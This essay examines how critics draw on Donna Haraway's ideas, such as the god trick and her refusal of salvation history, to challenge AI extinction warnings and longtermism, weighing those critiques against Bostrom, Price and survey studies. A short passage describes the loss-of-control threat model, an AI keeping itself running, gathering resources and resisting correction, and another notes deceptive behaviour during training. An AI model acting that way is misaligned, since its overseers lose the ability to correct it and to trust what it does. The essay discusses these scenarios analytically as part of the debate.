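# Donna Haraway's ideas in critiques of AI existential risk and longtermism

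## What Haraway argued and what her readers apply it to

Donna Haraway, born in Denver in 1944, is an American historian and philosopher of science and professor emerita at the University of California, Santa Cruz. She trained as a biologist, and she studies how the position of people who make knowledge and the stories they tell about technology shape what they find. The Praemium Erasmianum Foundation gave her the 2025 Erasmus Prize, a Dutch award for work in the humanities, social sciences and arts, according to its *Donna Haraway* (2025).

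Some critics use Haraway's ideas, or ideas close to hers, against people who warn that artificial intelligence could end humanity and people who want the far future to guide present decisions. They argue that both groups retell a religious story of doom and rescue, and that they pass off one group's fears and hopes as those of all humanity. Three of Haraway's texts bear on these charges, one about the nuclear arms race, one about the philosophy of science and one about ecological destruction.

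### No Eden and no apocalypse

Haraway wrote "A Cyborg Manifesto" in 1985, after the *Socialist Review* asked for reflections on the future of socialist feminism. Meghan O'Gieblyn's *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, 2026) recounts that many American feminists then saw technology as a tool of patriarchal oppression and contrasted it with a special bond between women and nature. Haraway distrusted that bond and instead proposed the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, as a political figure for a self with no pure origin.

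Early in *A Cyborg Manifesto* (in the 2016 edition), Haraway writes that the cyborg "is outside salvation history". Critics of how people talk about AI find this line useful. Salvation history is a story in which history moves from a fall, through a crisis, to final rescue or ruin. The term comes from Christian theology, but Haraway finds a similar plot in secular theories. Drawing on Hilary Klein, she argues that Marxism and psychoanalysis both start from an original unity that has to break up, and continue as a drama of growing domination over women and nature.

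Only someone who believes in a lost whole can wait for its return. Haraway's cyborg "skips the step of original unity", so unlike Frankenstein's monster, it does not expect its father to save it by restoring the garden. The cyborg is also not made of mud, so it "cannot dream of returning to dust". Haraway wonders whether this could let cyborgs "subvert the apocalypse of returning to nuclear dust".

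Haraway took the threat of catastrophe seriously. She wrote during Ronald Reagan's presidency, in the years of his "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, and she cites the $84 billion that the 1984 US defence budget allotted to command, control, communication and intelligence. She calls cyborgs the offspring of militarism and capitalism. From one perspective, she writes, a cyborg world means a final grid of control over the planet, and from another it means people who do not fear their kinship with animals and machines. She wants readers to hold both views at once, since "single vision produces worse illusions than double vision".

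Haraway's model of cyborg politics is the Livermore Action Group, an anti-nuclear coalition that wanted to convert the laboratories producing what she calls "the tools of technological apocalypse". So she accepted that a technology could kill on an enormous scale, and she admired people who organized against it. She objected to stories in which such an end is destined.

### The god trick and its twin

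The second charge draws on *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988), an essay about objectivity. Haraway writes that many feminist critics of science had adopted strong social constructionism, the view that every claim to knowledge is a move in a struggle for power. This view helped them challenge hostile science, but it also undermined claims that feminists themselves needed to make. She complains that they ended up with "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics". She wanted to admit that every knower has a history and still keep "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

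Haraway bases her argument on examples of vision. A dog has few retinal cells for colour and a large part of its nervous system devoted to smell, an insect has compound eyes, and a space probe sends back digital signals. Each picks up some things and misses others. She thinks the National Geographic Society's centenary volume forgets this when it shows the outer planets in colour pictures reassembled from such signals. It presents the pictures both as a technical feat and as a direct record of what is there, but she argues that no photograph is unmediated. She calls claiming to see everything from no particular position "the god trick", and her first objection is that nobody can see that way.

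The other fault is moral, because people who conceal where they stand avoid having to answer for what they claim. Haraway calls such claims irresponsible, by which she means "unable to be called into account".

From these two points she concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision," which sounds like a paradox. For her, objectivity means stating the position one sees from, taking responsibility for what one sees, and joining one's view with those of people in other positions. She calls the result "situated knowledges." It can address global topics as well as local ones, and she asks for connections across the whole earth, with communities of very unequal power translating their knowledge for one another.

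Haraway rejects relativism, the view that all accounts are equally partial and so equally good, as firmly as she rejects totalization, the claim that one account covers everything. She describes relativism as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally" and as the "perfect mirror twin" of totalization, and she regards both as god tricks. Totalization exempts a single position from scrutiny, while relativism treats all positions as equal, which spares everyone the work of finding out which account is better.

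She does prefer some positions to others, and she thinks people subject to power have "a decent chance to be on to the god trick". But she denies that their standpoints are innocent, wants them examined as critically as any other, and warns privileged writers against claiming to see from them. In her view, belonging to an oppressed group does not by itself produce knowledge. Her goal is still "better accounts of the world", which she is content to call science. The Praemium Erasmianum Foundation's *Laudatio* for her prize states more bluntly that she is not a relativist and that there is a real world people can know, though always from a particular position.

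Both halves of the essay's argument constrain anyone who uses it against warnings about AI. A critic can show that the warnings come from a small and unusual group, but on Haraway's view every claim, including the critic's, comes from a particular position. To go further, the critic has to show that the people giving the warnings hide their position or refuse to answer for it. Even then, only comparing the competing accounts can settle whether AI is dangerous.

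### Rescue, ruin and the present

Three decades after the cyborg essay, Haraway (2016) returned to the two endings in *Staying with the Trouble*, now with climate change and mass extinction in mind. Haraway rejects two responses to such a crisis. One is "a comic faith in technofixes, whether secular or religious", the belief that technology or God will come to the rescue. The other is the belief that "the game is over, it's too late". Martha Kenney, who reviewed the book for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, observes that the two responses look opposed but both lead people to do little. "Staying with the trouble" is Haraway's phrase for working on present damage without counting on rescue or giving up.

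This argument is about how beliefs affect people's conduct, so it applies against those who don't act because they expect rescue or ruin. It has much less force against someone who thinks a disaster is likely and spends a career trying to prevent it.

In the book's second chapter, *Tentacular Thinking*, Haraway (2016) asks how to think in such times without "self-indulgent and self-fulfilling myths of apocalypse". She prefers the word "urgencies" to "emergencies", because "emergency" suggests something close to apocalypse. She also adopts a view of extinction from Thom van Dooren, who studies birds close to dying out. He describes extinction as a slow unravelling that destroys many ways of life and isn't marked by any single event.

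In the same chapter, Haraway comes closest to making the charge of universalizing, which means presenting the view, interests or values of some people as those of everyone. She objects to the word "Anthropocene", the proposed name for a geological epoch created by humans, because it blames a general "Species Man" for what she traces to particular histories of markets, plantations, slavery and the killing of indigenous peoples. She adds that the term comes most easily to intellectuals in wealthy classes and regions. Her objection to blaming the whole species somewhat resembles critics' objection to describing AI risk as a danger facing all of humanity. Critics who extend her argument this way have to defend that step, because a few people can be to blame for a danger that everyone faces.

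Haraway accepts the science while rejecting the name. She approves of how the sociologist Bruno Latour treats the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Instead of accepting them automatically, he decides which findings are strong enough to trust and then takes a side. She writes that people who are sure they have the answers are "terribly dangerous", and that people who won't commit to some ways of living over others are equally dangerous. These are practical forms of the two errors she criticized in 1988.

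Haraway's attitude to the future is less clear. She recommends "eschewing futurism" in the book's introduction, but its eighth chapter is science fiction. She seems to accept imagining a future but object to people using a predicted one as an excuse to neglect the present.

### What Haraway herself says about AI

In January 2026 the journalist Laura Flanders interviewed Haraway for the television and radio programme Laura Flanders & Friends, which published the uncut conversation and an edited transcript, *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026). When Flanders asked for the most dangerous story now in circulation, Haraway named authoritarianism and its division of the world into friend and enemy.

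AI came up in the longer version when Flanders said that half the people she knew were terrified of it and half were excited that it might be the fix everyone needed. Haraway called herself "a both and sort of girl" and talked about ecology instead. Ecology owes much of its theory to the systems science that followed the Second World War, some of it done around a nuclear installation at Savannah River. Haraway saw in that science both a huge capacity for destruction and a deeper way of understanding the world.

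She went on to reject two escapes from the problems of technology: a "barely secularized story of return to Eden" and being "blissed out of the complexities of history in some kind of techno apocalypse". She had made the same pairing in 1985. The second phrase, though, suggests people lifted out of history, which is closer to a rapture than a massacre, so a critic who quotes it as a verdict on AI extinction scenarios is stretching its meaning. She also said that digital technologies are "technologies like any other" and that people need to become skilful with them.

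Haraway told Flanders that a new manifesto would have to deal with "the Open AI world". The uncut version makes clear that she meant the energy that computing consumes, lithium mining, drone warfare, algorithms built from mined databases, and "monocultures of the mind", by which she means a flattened, purely instrumental way of thinking.

Flanders closed by asking what the future would say about people today. Haraway admitted she was quite worried and called the loss of biodiversity permanent, then said she was "not very sympathetic to thinking about the future". She said the job is to improve a present that is "thick", with deep time in it. She added, without arguing the point further, that making the present livable offers the best chance of more livable futures. Someone who cares a great deal about the year 3000 could accept this claim about means, or could reply that some dangers need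 attention before they do any present harm.

In her *Acceptance Speech* for the Erasmus Prize in 2025, Haraway spoke of AI data centers that "remember and think for us (which us?)" while doing enormous ecological and social harm. Her question "which us?" expresses the worry about universalizing. The "cyborg apocalypses" in the same speech are events already under way, namely the censorship of climate and health data and the Russian drones killing people in Ukraine. Next Nature's *Donna Haraway* (2025) reports that she discussed climate change, war, migration and the pressure on democratic institutions in a lecture that year.

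Neither the speech nor either version of the interview mentions longtermism or human extinction through AI. Other people have applied Haraway's ideas to those subjects. Readers who apply her ideas to AI may also be concerned with different problems. O'Gieblyn's essay in The Yale Review, which is not about extinction, considers the cyborg in light of chatbots, sexual deepfakes and data labellers in the Global South who earn two dollars an hour. She doubts that blurring the line between human and machine can still be subversive when hardly anyone can see the line.

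### The talk under criticism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The second category includes outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse with no recovery.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. Critics do not always distinguish the two. AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies the social effects of automated systems, defines longtermism in its *Position Paper* as the idea that far-future effects "should dominate decision-making", so that the probability of human extinction gets more weight than building a hospital, for example. This definition fits the strong version but overstates the weaker one. Worry about existential risk also doesn't require longtermism,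 since an extinction in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now.

TESCREAL is a critical label that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres gave to seven movements, which they treat as one bundle:

- transhumanism, which aims to overcome human biological limits through technology
- extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, built on the expectation of machines that far surpass human intelligence
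- cosmism, in its modern form a programme of spreading intelligence through space
- rationalism, here an internet-centred community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism, which tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources
- longtermism

Few of the people in the bundle would use the label for themselves.

The best-known example of talk about AI existential risk is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and place that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

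The sentence commits its signatories to very little. It gives no probability, date or mechanism and does not mention distant generations, so a person could sign it and still reject longtermism. A critic with Haraway in mind will notice that some of the people warning of ruin run the companies that build the technology, and that the word "global" leaves open who sets the priority and who pays for it.

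Critics of longtermism and of arguments about AI existential risk differ in how much they depend on Haraway. Some use her idea of the god trick or her refusal of salvation history as a premise, so their argument suffers if they have misread her. Others borrow a phrase or list her among several names, and could delete the reference without weakening their argument. Still others make a similar charge independently and never mention her. Their arguments may be as good as those that rely on her, or better, but they aren't evidence that she influenced the debate, and refuting them doesn't refute her position unless the reply also answers her reasons.

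## The argument that AI doom and AI utopia are one salvation story

People who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to cure every disease seem to disagree completely. Some critics reply that both are telling one story with two endings, and that the story is Christian. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Talk about advanced AI casts it as both destroyer and redeemer. The same future machine either ends humanity or frees it from illness, scarcity and death.
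2. This plot matches Christian stories of the end times. In the Book of Revelation, earthquakes and falling stars wreck the old world, and then a New Jerusalem comes down from heaven.
3. The plot needs rescuers, and it gives the part to the few technologists who claim to understand the machine.
4. The harms that AI does now become a prelude, because nothing before the end matters much beside it.

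Careful reading can show that the doom and utopia stories are alike. Finding out whether their shared plot puts technologists in charge, or makes anyone neglect present harms, requires evidence about people and institutions.

The critics mostly take their account of apocalypse from scholars of religion, though Haraway's refusal of salvation history looks like the natural premise for their argument. One of these scholars, Robert Geraci, named the pattern "Apocalyptic AI" in 2008.

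### Zylinska's end of man

The fullest version of this argument is in *The End of Man* (2018), a short book mainly about the Anthropocene by Joanna Zylinska, a media theorist at Goldsmiths in London. Zylinska finds the Book of Revelation throughout the imagery of climate change, where fossil fuels blacken the sun and rising oceans threaten to move islands such as the Maldives out of their places. She worries more that the proposed solutions are biblical too. They promise that rescue will come from "a secularized yet godlike elsewhere", either another planet or an AI upgrade that turns humans into gods.

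Zylinska calls the revived hero of this story "Project Man 2.0." She argues that once people hear that humans have become a planet-wrecking species, they start to speak as a single "we" that must survive. In her view, this "we" is the old figure of Man, who broke the world and will now repair it. One of her examples is Mark Lynas's book *The God Species*, which opens by retelling the story of Craig Venter's synthetic genome of 2010 in the language of Genesis. Zylinska points out that Venter's team didn't create life from scratch, because they put the genome into an existing bacterial cell after removing the cell's own DNA. She also criticizes Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, in which death becomes a technical glitch. She complains that Harari's upgraded human is the same self-sufficient individual as before, with better parts.

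In this story, Man can leave Earth if the upgrade fails. In 2016 Elon Musk told the International Astronautical Congress that humanity could either stay on Earth and eventually go extinct or become a multi-planetary species. Zylinska reads this as another promise of the New Jerusalem, with a few bold men leading the way. She challenges the image of the lone genius with Hélène Mialet's study of Stephen Hawking, who also urged people to leave Earth. Mialet describes the computers, assistants and nurses that Hawking's work depended on, and treats him as an extreme case of how all great men of science work.

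Zylinska names Musk and Sam Altman among those who have embraced the idea that reality is a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: humans will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations very rarely simulate their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Zylinska picks out his remark that the beings running a simulation would be like gods to the people inside it. She thinks this picture comforts the powerful because everything changes in it except who is in charge. She may be right about its appeal, but that doesn't affect whether Bostrom's argument works.

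Her case is incomplete as a critique of AI doom, because the catastrophe in her book is ecological and AI appears almost entirely as an escape from it. Of Bostrom's work, she cites only the simulation paper, not *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the danger from AI. She comes closer to addressing AI doom in a short essay, *The End of Man, One More Time*, where she connects "apocalyptic prophecies about AI replacing 'us'" with the climate crisis. She suggests that the new wave of stories about AI may be an unacknowledged response to planetary problems, but doesn't argue for this at length.

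Zylinska makes narrow use of Haraway. She cites "Situated Knowledges" in a note to the word "situated", in a passage about what life is. Bostrom assumes that a mind could run on any suitable hardware. Zylinska answers that life is a process across a whole organism, or a cluster of them, and that nobody can simply extract it and install it elsewhere. Her point is about bodies, whereas Haraway's essay is about objectivity, and Zylinska never mentions the god trick. Another note cites Haraway's *The Companion Species Manifesto* for the idea that relations come before the individuals in them. *A Cyborg Manifesto* is not in the bibliography, and Zylinska mentions the cyborg theories of the 1980s only to say that Silicon Valley is reviving them. She draws on Haraway for her picture of the self, but her diagnosis of apocalypse owes much more to the theologian Catherine Keller.

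Keller also supplied the term "counter-apocalypse" for acknowledging that one's own stance is apocalyptic and then trying to "interrupt the habit". Zylinska's feminist version draws on the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who followed matsutake mushroom pickers in Oregon's forests, many of them South East Asian immigrants without regular jobs. Tsing treats precarity, "life without the promise of stability", as the normal condition of the present. A feminist counterapocalypse means accepting this, giving up waiting for rescue, and asking how people can live together, and with other species, on a damaged planet. Zylinska insists that it isn't anti-technological. It is close in spirit to Haraway's "staying with the trouble" and equally hard to turn into a rule, because people who accept precarity still have to decide whether a particular AI system is safe to release.

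### From a medieval monk to the Singularity

An artist who works with AI took the comparison further back in time in a 2024 paper for CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. He starts with Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Humanity would enter a realm of pure spirit in the last age, which was always just about to arrive.

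The artist maps this scheme onto the six epochs of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Matter and DNA correspond to the age of the Father, and brains and tools to the age of the Son. The age of the Spirit corresponds to the merger of human and machine intelligence, after which the universe "wakes up". He reads transhumanist AI as a universal god that promises everyone paradise and makes them obsolete, while displacing other peoples' ideas of intelligence. He instead proposes "polytheistic AI", meaning many systems, each built on the values of a particular people. To support this, he reads Genesis as a story about several gods, each bound to its own people. He admits that the philosophy of myth he borrows can slide into "blood and soil" politics.

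His argument parallels Haraway's, though his references include nothing by her. He uses "speculative fabulation", a phrase found in her later work, but he traces fabulation to the critic Robert Scholes and later writers such as Saidiya Hartman.

Fitting Kurzweil's six epochs into Joachim's three ages proves little, since almost any history with a beginning, a middle and an end would fit. The artist has better support in the historian David Noble, who traced Joachim's influence on Western ideas of technological progress. But Kurzweil is an enthusiast, so the evidence is again mostly about utopia. To extend the argument to people who warn of extinction, the artist relies on transhumanism's influence on AI safety research. That influence is real, but a person can share the worry about extinction without believing in a coming paradise.

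### Rival stories with the same urgency

Doom and utopia look less like two halves of one story in the work of Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*. They compared one manifesto from each of three camps:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and calls for a global "off switch" for its development.
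- The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance if markets can build freely, and treats regulation as the enemy.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) expects AI to deepen inequality unless affected communities lead the research and can refuse harmful systems.

MIRI and Andreessen are opponents, and Andreessen treats worry about existential risk as an obstacle to progress. But Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts share a form. Each describes a future that will come unless people adopt one drastic remedy, which pushes other remedies out of policy. This applies to the critics of doom too, so technologists are not the only people who tell such stories.

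Oldenburg and Papyshev call the shared form "deterministic", which seems too strong. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and MIRI and DAIR both say that people can still change the outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev also study only one text per camp and leave open how such ideas reach policymakers. They read the 2023 US executive order, which used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a regulatory trigger, as a sign that officials equate scale with danger. They may be right, but officials might also have chosen computing power because they could measure it. Their framework comes from Sheila Jasanoff's work on collective visions of technology, and they don't cite Haraway.

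### Does the shape count against the prediction?

A prediction can have the shape of a religious story and still be true. Climate change, Zylinska's own subject, is an example. She reads the whole climate story as apocalypse, but she also complains that "we are nowhere near solving the climate issues". Warnings about nuclear war have the same shape, and Haraway took that danger seriously in 1985. If resembling Revelation were a reason to doubt warnings about AI, it would also be a reason to doubt warnings about climate change and nuclear war.

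The likeness is still a good reason to look at the evidence, because people raised on a story may accept a prediction that fits it on less evidence than they would normally ask for. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to extinction, one of which is people misusing AI to make weapons. Researchers showed in 2022 that a system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The weapons scenario doesn't fit the salvation plot, because nobody in it is redeemed.

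On the other route, people lose control of a system because they can't specify exactly what they want it to do. Almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. If it can also improve its own intelligence, it may outstrip people and be able to resist correction by the time they notice that its goals are wrong. A sceptic may well reject the leap in intelligence, which is the step that looks most like myth, but would need to do so with arguments about computers rather than the history of Christianity.

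Concern about AI now also rests partly on what AI systems have done. Even Oldenburg and Papyshev, who distrust doom stories, list deceptive behaviour during training among the problems that a rule based on computing power misses. Such behaviour is very far from extinction, but it is evidence of how these systems act, and that evidence doesn't depend on apocalyptic stories such as the Book of Revelation.

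In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that critics also get the burden of proof wrong. He is responding to dismissals such as the remark, quoted in the *Washington Post*, that these claims "sound closer to a religion than research". He holds that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100.

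Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude benchmark for a technology that might kill everyone. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths.

The obvious objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price grants that this worry is reasonable but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI aren't tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

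Critics can answer that the salvation story has inflated such guesses, and it might have. But a 5 percent estimate would have to be inflated 500,000-fold for the correct figure to be as low as Price's benchmark, and nothing in the comparison with Revelation supports a correction that large. Price's principle is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't specify what to do about it, and that limit suits the critics.

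### The claim of distraction

The charge that doom stories treat present harms as a mere prelude to catastrophe is the easiest part of the argument to test. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. In their reconstruction, critics claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians to future systems. The critics say these effects distract from present harms such as misinformation and biased software.

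Risto Uuk and his co-authors find most of the argument that existential risk distracts from AI's present harms unsupported. They say the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played risks down. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that priorities sometimes compete, since cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Uuk isn't a neutral judge, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. A handful of political examples can show that distraction isn't inevitable, but not how often it happens.

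Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

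The extinction stories raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

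In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which does point towards distraction. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests some differences turn up by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third study found no such drop.

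The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. Participants didn't have to choose between concerns, as a funder with one grant to give or a parliament with time for one bill must. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas as open questions.

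Some evidence also suggests that extinction stories engage the public less than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want more public engagement with AI governance. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

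### Who gets to do the rescuing

In their best reply, the critics accept that the danger may be real but argue that a story about danger also suggests what to do and who should do it. If a superhuman machine will either destroy or save us, the natural remedy is for the right people to build the right machine first, which suits the companies already building it. Zylinska makes the same complaint about climate change. She says Silicon Valley recasts it as a technical problem with a technical fix, which leaves the economy unchanged and gives the "god class" a way to escape.

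There are other ways to respond to the same danger. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer, "don't build one", and DAIR's manifesto defends the right to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. A high probability of catastrophe is, if anything, a reason to take these responses more seriously, though they seem like failures of nerve to people who accept the salvation story.

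This rejoinder applies better to a company that warns of extinction and offers its own product as protection than to MIRI, which wants development halted and casts no laboratory as the saviour. Oldenburg and Papyshev would still object that MIRI's remedy favours experts and central authority over everyone else. They propose trying out policies on a small scale, recording the harms and revising, much as nuclear regulators learned from accidents. They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to revise, and they leave that question open. So even a critic who rejects the story's rescuers needs some estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is to judge whether this approach would work.

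## The argument that existential risk speaks for everyone from nowhere

In the second argument, critics say that a small group of researchers and executives estimates the danger AI poses to humanity from its own position and values, then presents the answer as if it came from no position at all. Haraway calls this the god trick. Most of these critics make the charge without drawing on her work, and two of the sharpest come from the field they criticize.

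### Bostrom's sum

In his 2013 article "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", for example, Nick Bostrom values what an existential catastrophe would destroy at more than 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, even without counting space colonies or minds running on computers. He gets 10<sup>16</sup> by assuming that a billion people live on Earth at any one time, each for a century, over a billion years.

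Suppose that someone can make the catastrophe less likely by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10<sup>−2</sup> and a millionth is 10<sup>−6</sup>, so the risk falls by 10<sup>−8</sup>:

10<sup>16</sup> lives × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

On this reckoning, the tiny reduction is worth as much as saving a hundred million people. David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, opens a series of blog posts with this passage and argues that such estimates are inflated. The answer depends heavily on which lives go in:

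| Lives counted | Number | Expected lives saved if the risk falls by 10<sup>−8</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 80 |
| Future people on Earth | 10<sup>16</sup> | 100 million |
| Simulated people across space | 10<sup>58</sup> | 10<sup>50</sup> |

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) explains that Bostrom gets the last number by imagining that our descendants explore the stars and turn matter into computers that run happy simulated people. The answer grows more than a millionfold between the first row and the second, although the danger and the remedy stay the same.

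A reader who accepts the middle row has to accept four things, one of which is the probability. Nobody can measure a change of one in a hundred million in the chance of something that has never happened. Bostrom needs the number only as an illustration, but anyone who uses such a calculation to choose between an AI project and a malaria programme needs a real figure. They also need to be sure that the project won't raise the risk.

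The reader also has to put everything valuable on one scale, where a life is a unit to multiply. This makes lives interchangeable, so someone who might be born in 800,000 years counts for as much as someone who is ill today. Cremer and Kemp describe this as treating humans as containers of value. The last assumption, which is easy to miss, is that the calculation can leave out the person who does it and whoever pays for the project or gains from it.

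The probability, the scale and the equal weight are all judgements rather than pure arithmetic, and people in different positions would make them differently. Haraway's complaint applies here, because no one has to answer for a judgement that appears to have no author.

### Extinction and lost potential

Extinction and the loss of humanity's potential both count as existential catastrophes. Extinction would mean the end of everyone, whatever they believed and wherever they lived, but someone has to define humanity's potential before anyone can say it has been lost.

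One of Bostrom's four kinds of existential catastrophe is never reaching technological maturity, by which he means the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same class as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

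Cremer and Kemp (2021) first made their case in *Democratising Risk* from within the field, while working at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They call the study of global catastrophes vital, but criticise what they call the Techno-Utopian Approach, a mixture of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians hold that people should produce as much well-being as possible, summed over everyone who will ever live.

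Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share this mixture is suggestive but indirect. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90 percent were men. Neither survey measured what the general public wants from the far future, and Cremer and Kemp call for research that would. They also grant that a view can be rare and still be right. They worry about this view's influence because the main research centres sit in a few elite universities, very rich donors support much of the work, and governments have started to listen.

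In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord seems to avoid the problem by leaving open what humanity's "potential" is. He wants humanity to bring existential risk down to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this gets the order wrong, because nobody can tell whether the threat to humanity's potential is low without some idea of what that potential is, or guard against a permanent dystopia without deciding what makes a society dystopian. They also ask who Ord means by "we" when he writes that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think.

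They add that Bostrom puts his transhumanist values into his definition openly, which complicates the charge against him because readers can see those values and reject them. A neutral-sounding word like "potential" can carry the same values unnoticed, even by the researcher who uses it. By Haraway's standard, the newer and more cautious definition is therefore more suspect.

The definition of existential risk affects which AI policies seem sensible. Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years. Yet by Cremer and Kemp's account, he recommends safety research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. That advice makes sense to someone who thinks giving up advanced technology would itself be a catastrophe, but someone who only wants to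 avoid extinction might prefer a moratorium.

### Whose voices and whose crisis

Other critics look at who gets heard. *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, a June 2023 essay in UMBAU, an online journal of the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, attacks the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems. The letter contains four questions that begin "Should we", and the last is about losing control of "our civilization".

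The essay criticizes the signatories for writing as though they were the first to see a danger. Feminist scholars and technology workers, many of them Black women, had criticized the industry for years over surveillance, discrimination and concentrated power. The letter cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, in a footnote, but uses their warning about machine-written text to support a scenario that Bender and Gebru reject. The essay contrasts an abstract, endangered "humanity" with the particular people whom technology companies harm now.

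Haraway appears in one sentence, in a passage about corporate philanthropy in the Global South, as a scholar who showed that social and historical circumstances shape technologies. The essay doesn't mention the god trick and would lose nothing by leaving her out. Its larger weakness is that it calls the letter's central claim nonsense, partly on the grounds that ChatGPT is a text generator with no idea what it is doing. That was a judgement about one product in 2023, and nobody can predict what later systems will do from the record of who ignored whom.

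For her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) examined British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release. A keyword search found 423 articles, and she judged 196 of them, from 33 newspapers, to be relevant. She read five closely using critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language supports or resists power. All five relied only on male sources from the global north, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton came up often.

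Horváthová chose only five articles, and chose them to cover a range of themes, so they can't show how common the pattern is. One of them, an opinion piece in the *Guardian*, dismisses talk of extinction as silly, and its sources are all men too. The narrowness may therefore have as much to do with how British newspapers cover AI as with the idea of existential risk. Horváthová doesn't use Haraway, and builds instead on Judy Wajcman's feminist work on technology and on Vincent Mosco's and Roland Barthes's work on myth. But she does something Haraway asks for when she states her left-wing politics and her opposition to talk of distant AI catastrophes before giving her results.

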